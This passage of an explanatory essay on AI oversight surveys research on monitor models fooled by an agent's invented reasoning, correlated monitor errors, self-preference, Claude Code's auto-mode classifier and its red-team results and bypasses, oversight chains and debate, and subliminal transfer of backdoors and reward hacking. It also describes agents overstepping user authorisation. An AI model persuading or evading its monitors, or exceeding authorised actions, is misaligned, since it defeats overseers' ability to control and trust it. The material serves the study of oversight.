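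Several more obvious measures did not reliably help. These included telling every programmer to take personal responsibility, requiring programmers to refer concerns to the project manager, and having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. All the models were Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

This suggests that the firm would gain less from adding another reviewer than from making one agent responsible for confirming every changed account number, with the power to stop the payment. That agent would also have to check the numbers against a source other than the shared drive, or it would confirm the fraudster's number.

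### The same failures among people

Assumed checking is a familiar problem in human organisations. Srinivasan and colleagues draw on studies of bystanders in emergencies and on research into the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Human managers would also recognise the single measure that helped the sepsis teams most, a safety lead with authority over the whole job.

People can be fooled by impersonators too, and the fraudster who wrote to the purchasing manager relied on that. But employees know their colleagues' voices and faces and have worked with them for years, while a coordinating agent may have only a roster entry to go by. Anyone who can edit that entry can change whom the agent consults.

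Agents and people differ most in how they lose track of where information came from. People also forget where they heard things, and a clerk might well have paid the wrong account from the same file. But a clerk who gets a request from a colleague knows that it came from the colleague and not from the purchasing manager, and she can ask either of them where the new account number came from. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an ordinary sub-agent works in a separate context, returns only a summary and has no tool for asking the user questions. It could mention its doubts in the summary, but by then it may have made the payment. Developers designed the handoff this way partly to keep the main conversation short, and they could let a sub-agent ask the user questions without training a better model.

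## Monitor models

A monitor model usually has less information than the safety lead in the sepsis experiment. It receives some record of what another model has read, done or written, often with the user's request and a list of rules. It returns a decision to allow or block, a risk score or a warning, and ordinary software acts on that output. At the firm, a payment goes to the bank as soon as the monitor allows it, and the purchasing manager relies on that decision without seeing it.

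A firm that uses a monitor model relies on transitive trust deliberately, because it trusts the monitor in order to trust the payments the monitor allows. This is reasonable when the monitor bases its verdict on evidence that the model it judges doesn't control. The trust can be misplaced if the monitor reads an argument written by that model, if it makes the same mistakes as that model, or if the firm assumes the verdict covers more than the monitor checked.

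### Reading the agent's own account

Agents commonly write out their reasoning before they act. Developers often pass this reasoning to the monitor because it may reveal a bad plan or explain an odd step, but it also lets the agent defend its actions to the monitor. Monitor persuasion occurs when the reasoning changes the monitor's verdict on the same actions.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how an agent's stated reasoning affects a judge model's verdict, using 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites. In one, the user wanted a hot spring package from 30 March, and the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, marked the task as failed because the date was wrong. The researchers then rewrote only the agent's reasoning, so that the agent claimed to have chosen 30 March and received confirmation from the site. The judge now marked the task as a success, although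 the clicks and screenshots were the same. Invented progress of this kind raised the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed by 20 to 30 percentage points, and a more confident tone alone typically raised it by 5 to 10. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase only from 27 points to 18.

An explanation can mislead a model acting as a judge even when it isn't designed to persuade. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models mark answers to questions about images. Given only the answer, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong ones on average. With an ordinary explanation attached, they rejected 29.7%, and explanations designed to persuade had about the same effect. They also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%), so the explanations mostly made them more willing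 to accept any answer. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed that the judges were catching fewer errors.

Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations, though explanations did sway Luna on a separate set of images. Better models may therefore resist persuasion. A developer can prevent such persuasion more reliably by keeping the agent's explanation out of the monitor's input.

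### Monitors that miss the same things

Suppose the firm adds another monitor, so that a payment goes through only if both allow it, and each misses 10% of dangerous payments. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they tend to miss the same payments, the joint rate is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the miss rate of each monitor and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The firm expected the extra monitor to remove nine tenths of the misses, and it removes less than half.

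Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar real models' errors are. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. The researchers therefore compared the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect by chance from independent models of the same accuracy:

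(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The measure counts two wrong answers as agreement only when they are the same, and it accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67%, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice questions with known answers and the Llama model 51%.

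Goel and colleagues also compared pairs of models from different developers, drawn from 130 models of different abilities, and found that more capable models made more similar errors. If this continues, monitors will become less independent as the work becomes harder for people to check. They acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that it causes the higher marks. The models are also old now, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same link between accuracy and similar errors in a separate collection of models. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

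Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, but many of the questions divided the annotators, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. Those ambiguous questions are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing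 the better of two responses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Choosing an extra monitor from a different developer may only slightly reduce the errors that monitors share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes to read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models as they judged whether claims were true. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors (0.26 on average, against 0.36 within a family), but still jointly accepted 8.9% of the false claims, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

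Their general formula gives the joint miss rate of two monitors as *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the individual miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between misses. Switching to a more independent monitor can therefore raise the joint rate if that monitor is less accurate. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a much larger difference than that between related and unrelated pairs. The firm should therefore test particular pairs on known fraudulent payments rather than choose by brand.

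For cases where nobody knows the right answers, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But two monitors that wrongly accept that the fraudster's account belongs to the supplier will probably also reject the opposite claim, so the test can't distinguish their shared error from a correct answer.

### When a model reviews its own work

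One reason not to let a model judge itself is that the judge may share the errors of the model it is judging. Another is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges marked against specific criteria, and found that it was stronger when they recognised the output as their own.

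Some of this may not be favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that on questions a model finds hard, its answers tend to be bad and its marking is unreliable. They took cases where a judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave the replacements. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance under this comparison. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared in blind marking, but that labelling work as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true.

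For a monitor, where the action appears may matter more. Developers can ask an agent to check its last step in the same conversation, which is simple and uses less compute, or they can copy the step into a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models were more lenient in the same conversation. For software repairs, they measured how reliably a model rated a working repair above a broken one, where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the repair in a single response. In one setting, the leniency made a monitor five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction.

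Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of Chae's labels. The tasks may explain the difference, because Chae and colleagues used one with no correct answers, where a label can influence the score more. Khullar and colleagues also warn that ordinary tests can hide the leniency, because they often use stored actions from other models, where it is much weaker. A monitor can therefore pass its tests and do worse on the agent it was meant to check. Starting a new conversation for each check largely avoids the leniency.

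### What a verdict covers

The firm's monitor allowed the redirected payment because a document supported it. The document did support the payment, but someone in accounts may take the monitor's approval to mean that the money is going to the right person.

Coding agents raise the same problem because a short command can run code that the command doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in each project defines what the command deletes, so the same command deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A monitor that receives only the command can't tell these projects apart.

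The researchers built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but the command ran harmful code in one version and harmless code in the other. A model assigned to approve or block commands read the whole conversation and still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. The researchers then ran each command in a sandbox and gave the model a report of what had changed. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. The report gave the model evidence that stricter instructions would not have supplied. But the method works only for actions that software can undo, which rules out bank transfers. An attacker might also write code that is harmless in the sandbox and does its damage later.

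### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a good example of how designers can limit these problems, and of what it costs them. Claude Code normally asks the user before running commands. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead. By November 2026, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. It works as follows:

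1. A probe scans what tools return, such as web pages and files, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules deal with the simple cases. File reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Anthropic's configuration guide adds that a user's own rules can block an action or require a prompt before the classifier is involved.
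3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it goes over the same input again with step-by-step reasoning and makes a final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

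Users often grant broad permissions to avoid prompts, for example by allowing every Python command. Auto mode suspends the broad rules it recognises, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

The classifier receives only part of the conversation:

| Material | Given to the classifier? | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | They show what the user authorised | They are often vague |
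| Agent's tool calls | Yes | They show what the agent is about to do | Their text may not reveal their effects |
| Agent's prose | No | It could argue for a bad action | Honest explanations are lost too |
| Tool results | No | Strangers' instructions arrive here | The source of a value disappears |

In Anthropic's example, an agent reads a file telling it to send the user's secret keys to a web address. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for one. When Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

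The loss of provenance is a more serious drawback. If an agent wants to delete job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a database or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection. At the firm, such a classifier would receive the manager's request to pay the suppliers and the agent's payment order, but not the email that supplied the account number. Without the email, the classifier could not be manipulated by the fraudster, but it also could not detect that the number came from one.

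Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the classifier now receives the state of the project's files before a command that could discard work. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. These checks give the classifier facts about the environment without relying on the agent's account.

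The classifier checks each delegated task before the sub-agent starts, then reviews everything the sub-agent did once it finishes, because planted text may have hijacked a sub-agent whose original task was harmless. The first check can stop the work, but the second only adds a warning to the results, so the coordinating agent must decide how much to believe. By then, the sub-agent's actions may already have caused harm.

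Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both the probe and a classifier that never reads the planted text. Giving the two layers different inputs is an attempt to reduce *ρ*, and it probably works for prompt injection. It helps less with mistakes that come from training, since in March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was judging other Claude models.

### What the tests of auto mode support

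Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test cases | Number | Error measured | Quick decision only | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The extra reasoning makes the system far less annoying but also lets more dangerous actions through.

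Anthropic, the developer, ran these tests itself. The 0.4% comes from a large sample of real work, so it should be a good estimate for Anthropic's staff, though other companies' work may differ. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The 5.7% is statistically more precise, but only for the kinds of leak that Anthropic generated.

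In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that ambiguous requests might cause such errors.

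Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested that weakness with 128 requests whose goal was clear but whose limits were not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. Of all the actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them later in the project's version history, but this helps only if someone does. Even when the classifier did judge an unauthorised action, it missed 70.3% of them. Ji and colleagues stress that these results do not contradict the 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks.

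Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on their tasks with hidden harmful code, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced its classifier with their own approver, which received a report of each command's effects, the figure fell to 6.9%. Both approvers ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the experiment compares the two designs and doesn't measure how well Anthropic's own classifier performs.

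Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, whose *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot campaign against the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across attacks that Anthropic had seen and others that Apollo had held back. Among the held-back attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

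In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts worked against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09% worked on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Willison asked for more independent confirmation after the August results. Later that month, Johann Rehberger found a way past auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

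### Comparison with human approvers

Auto mode replaces a human approver, so it could make many mistakes and still be an improvement. Anthropic's August post reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a practice environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures imply these paired results:

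| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have let through 110 dangerous commands, compared with 116 under auto mode alone. The human check added little because testers approved nearly everything. Their errors were almost unrelated to auto mode's, with a correlation of about 0.09, so similarity between the two does not explain the small improvement.

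The experiment is good evidence that people who click through many routine prompts miss obvious dangers. It is weaker evidence about a programmer protecting her own work, because the testers had no project to lose. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. And the study doesn't establish that auto mode would catch 89% of dangers in ordinary use, where a harmful command may look much like a routine one.

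Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users may choose different modes for different tasks, which could explain some of the difference, and a model graded the harm.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. How well they do this probably depends on how often Claude Code asks for permission. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those plan rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that users read the plans.

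## Chains of oversight

People read an agent's plans more carefully than its permission prompts, but careful reading helps only if the reader can tell a good plan from a bad one. The purchasing manager can check a list of ten payments but not a redesign of the firm's accounting software. Similarly, a model that knows more than its developers will produce work they can't check. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker overseers use AI help to supervise models more capable than themselves.

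That help has to come from some model, and the developers need a reason to trust it. The usual proposal is a chain in which people check a model weak enough for them to understand, use it to help check a somewhat stronger one, and continue upwards. Anyone who relies on the last model then relies on every check below it. Here the transitive trust is intended, but whatever justified it at the bottom of the chain may no longer hold at the top. Oversight of this kind is still mostly a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production.

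### Iterated amplification

An early design for such a chain is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human expert works in a team with several copies of a model, and the model learns from the team:

1. The expert takes a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions.
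3. The expert combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to predict the team's answer from the question alone.

The model can then do alone roughly what the team did before, so a team with the improved model can take on harder questions. The only standard of a good answer is how the expert splits questions and combines the results, and no outside score guides the process.

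Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. The model learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers in ordinary training. They acknowledge that these experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up real problems this way.

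The argument for trusting the final model has the form of a proof by induction. In the base case, the untrained model answers at random and contributes nothing, so the team is in effect the expert alone, whom we trust by assumption. The inductive step is that if one version of the model is trustworthy, so is the team built on it, and so is the next version, which learns from that team.

This step depends on two claims. The first is that a trustworthy person with trustworthy assistants gives trustworthy answers, which could fail if a question doesn't split cleanly into parts. The second is that training preserves trustworthiness, which the paper itself gives a reason to doubt. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model will generally not follow the team's procedure and may solve the problem in a totally different way. The model learns to match the team's answers to the training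 questions, but may reach them for other reasons.

Each step in a chain of oversight must preserve trustworthiness, which here means something like answering as honestly as the model can, including on questions that nobody will check. Developers can only establish that a model gave acceptable answers to test questions they chose and could judge. A model can pass every such test without being trustworthy. If the third model in a chain does this, it will help to judge the fourth, and from then on a pass shows only that a possibly dishonest overseer approved, so every later model could have a perfect record without being trustworthy.

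More tests at each link reduce this risk, but they mostly cover work the model has already done. Its next job is to help judge a more capable model, and a model that does its own work well may still judge others poorly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the expert's team also inspects the model whenever it changes, but that team includes the model from the previous link.

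Small changes can also add up unnoticed. Suppose developers accept each new model if it differs from its predecessor on at most 2% of a fixed set of questions. After ten rounds, the newest model could differ from the original on 20% of them, even though every comparison passed. *SAHOO* (2026) therefore measures drift against the first model. This is sensible, but the first model is a poor standard for questions that were too hard for it. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, developers must recheck any guarantees about the old mechanism.

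### How errors grow along a chain

If a chain has ten links and each fails 2% of the time, the chance that all ten hold is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one failure. With 50 links, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. To keep that chance to 2% for ten links, each link could fail only about 0.2% of the time. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026), a paper on business agents, does the same calculation for ten steps that are each 95% reliable and gets about a 60% chance that all ten succeed. It calls the result an intuition, not a fitted model, because the calculation ignores correlation between steps and the cost of redoing work.

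The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that each link fails 2% of the time regardless of whether the others fail. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one failure could range from 2%, if the links always fail together, to 20%, if no two ever do. Shared errors therefore lower this figure, because one failure is enough to break a chain. They raised the joint miss rate of two monitors because a bad payment gets through only if both miss it. The lower figure is not very reassuring, because when all the links fail together, no working link remains to catch the error.

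Later links in the chain may correct an early failure. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that the tenth model is untrustworthy falls from 18% to 12%. If each has a 50% chance, it falls below 4%. Recovery is likely only if later links have evidence that didn't come through the failed one. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which models software pipelines, points out that a repair is often a second attempt by the same agent, with the same blind spots. In an oversight chain, the failed model also helps to choose its successor, so one failure can make the next more likely.

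An overseer's random grading mistakes tend to average out over many training examples, but the model being trained learns the consistent ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, within its theoretical framework, that training a strong model briefly on a weaker model's labels does not remove the weaker model's bias.

Successful corrections can make the corrected component look better than it is. In simulations in *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a rule that judged components by their corrected output gave them 36% too much authority, and longer chains hid more of the weakness. The simulations use the same assumptions as the paper's theory, so they test its algebra more than whether it holds for real systems. Developers can avoid the problem by recording each model's errors before anyone corrects them.

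### Measuring the links

The 2% above is invented. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate real figures in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this. They used the results to fit a rating for each role on the Elo scale used in chess. They then related these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. A model 400 points ahead of another on Chatbot Arena should win about ten votes for each one it loses.

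They then estimated how often a chain would succeed if the final model were 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

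The debate figure looks far better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The estimates also fall as the gap widens, and they assume that the developers choose the best number of steps.

Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates another chance to fail. In the model by Engels and colleagues, an overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

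and the whole chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step. Take the simplest case, in which skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and suppose the total gap is 400 points. The result depends heavily on whether the game favours the overseer when the two sides have equal general ability:

| Steps | Game favours the overseer by 400 points | Game favours neither side |
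|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

In the first case two steps are best, and in the second every extra step makes things worse. Engels and colleagues prove that in this simple case, when the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches 2.3 for every 400 points. In three of their four games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so the best number of steps rose with the gap. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middling gap and one for a large gap, because stronger attackers more often produced a working backdoor. Long chains are therefore worth building only where checking is easier than cheating, or becomes easier as models improve.

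The percentages are not forecasts, because the researchers played single games and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They warn that real steps may reduce or worsen each other's errors. The models were also instructed to deceive, and are now old. A deeper problem is that the calculation treats each defeated opponent as the trusted overseer for the next step. An overseer that finds a backdoor learns that the program is unsafe, but this does not make the model that wrote the program more trustworthy.

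Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the process for every new generation of models. By their formula, even a 2% risk each time would make a loss of control more likely than not after about 35 generations.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to avoid having to trust the model that gives the answer. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The judge needn't believe either model, because each can win by exposing the other's falsehoods.

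*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the change and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to a single question, such as whether the live system uses the version of a library that the documentation describes. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

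Debate shifts trust to the judge and to the assumption that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. Evidence on whether debate makes judges more accurate is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Their accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

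The comparison is a little unfair to the AI judges because they already knew most of the answers, whereas the researchers had arranged for about half the people to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. But an oversight chain needs AI judges wherever there is too much work for people, and the result for people can't be assumed to hold for them. The researchers also say that the benefit for people carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

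### Arguments with no flaw that anyone can find

Even a perfect judge can fail if the honest debater can't show where an argument goes wrong. In an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is false and both debaters may know it, but neither can find the false step with a feasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them.

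A dishonest debater claims that a composite number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but unless her opponent can factor the number, he can only guess which range to challenge. She then divides that range in the same way, and the debate probably ends at a small range that contains no factor. The judge correctly confirms this, so the dishonest debater wins. Obfuscated arguments of this kind came up in earlier experiments with debate.

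Prover-estimator debate changes what the opponent has to do. It works roughly as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim into smaller ones.
4. Bob gives probabilities for these. Alice gains points if they contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and Bob loses the same number.
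5. They continue until a subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the last points depend on that judgement.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice offers ten ranges and exactly one contains a factor. Bob can say the number is almost certainly not prime and each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice will probably pick a range without one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. She can't do better because she doesn't know where the factor is.

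Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more compute than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. Formally, if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a fixed number.

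The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives *ρ* = 4 however many studies there are. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has *ρ* = 10, because ten separate 2% risks can add up to 20%. Long deductions are therefore at a disadvantage even when correct. The protocol cannot distinguish a true but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting an obfuscated one, but it means the developers lose some correct answers.

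The guarantee could also require a lot of computation. The honest prover's expected reward may be as small as 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. Bob's estimates must be more precise than this for the reward to be meaningful, and the proved bound on his computation grows with the square of the precision. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, which must therefore stay small.

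The original version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability didn't support the proof. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The theorem now establishes that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise notes that a safety argument based on debate needs further assumptions about how training converges and what it explores.

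### A trait hidden in numbers

Whichever method the developers use, at the end of each link one model's output becomes another's training data. The data is then an intermediary too, and developers usually vouch for it by filtering it.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a filter can let through a trait that it was never able to detect, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

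1. A model called the teacher receives an instruction to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The model named the cat in 3.1% of its answers before training, 2.9% after training on number lists from a teacher with no preference, and 91.1% after training on number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. The 2.9% result shows that training on number lists does not by itself cause the increase.

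The effect depends heavily on the set-up. Nief and colleagues found that it nearly disappeared when they tested the student with a different system prompt from the one used in training. They argued that it was a by-product of LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat 3% of the time after full training of all its weights, and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA add-on. But with 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found transfer without LoRA in a much smaller model. LoRA therefore strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it.

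Cloud and colleagues concluded that the preference transfers only if teacher and student share a base model, the model both were trained from. A likely reason is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it generates, and for a student with the same starting weights, acquiring the preference is a simple way to reproduce those changes. Feng and colleagues later found transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

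An animal preference is harmless, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) could not use the original method to transfer a more complex bias, the phrase "AI is superior to humans". But *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, though it also found the effect sensitive to the exact set-up. These results show that such transfer is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

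### Judges related to the models they rate

The teacher model that writes a student model's training data may also influence the judge that rates the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define preference leakage as a judge giving a student inflated marks because the judge is related to the student's teacher. The judge and teacher may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

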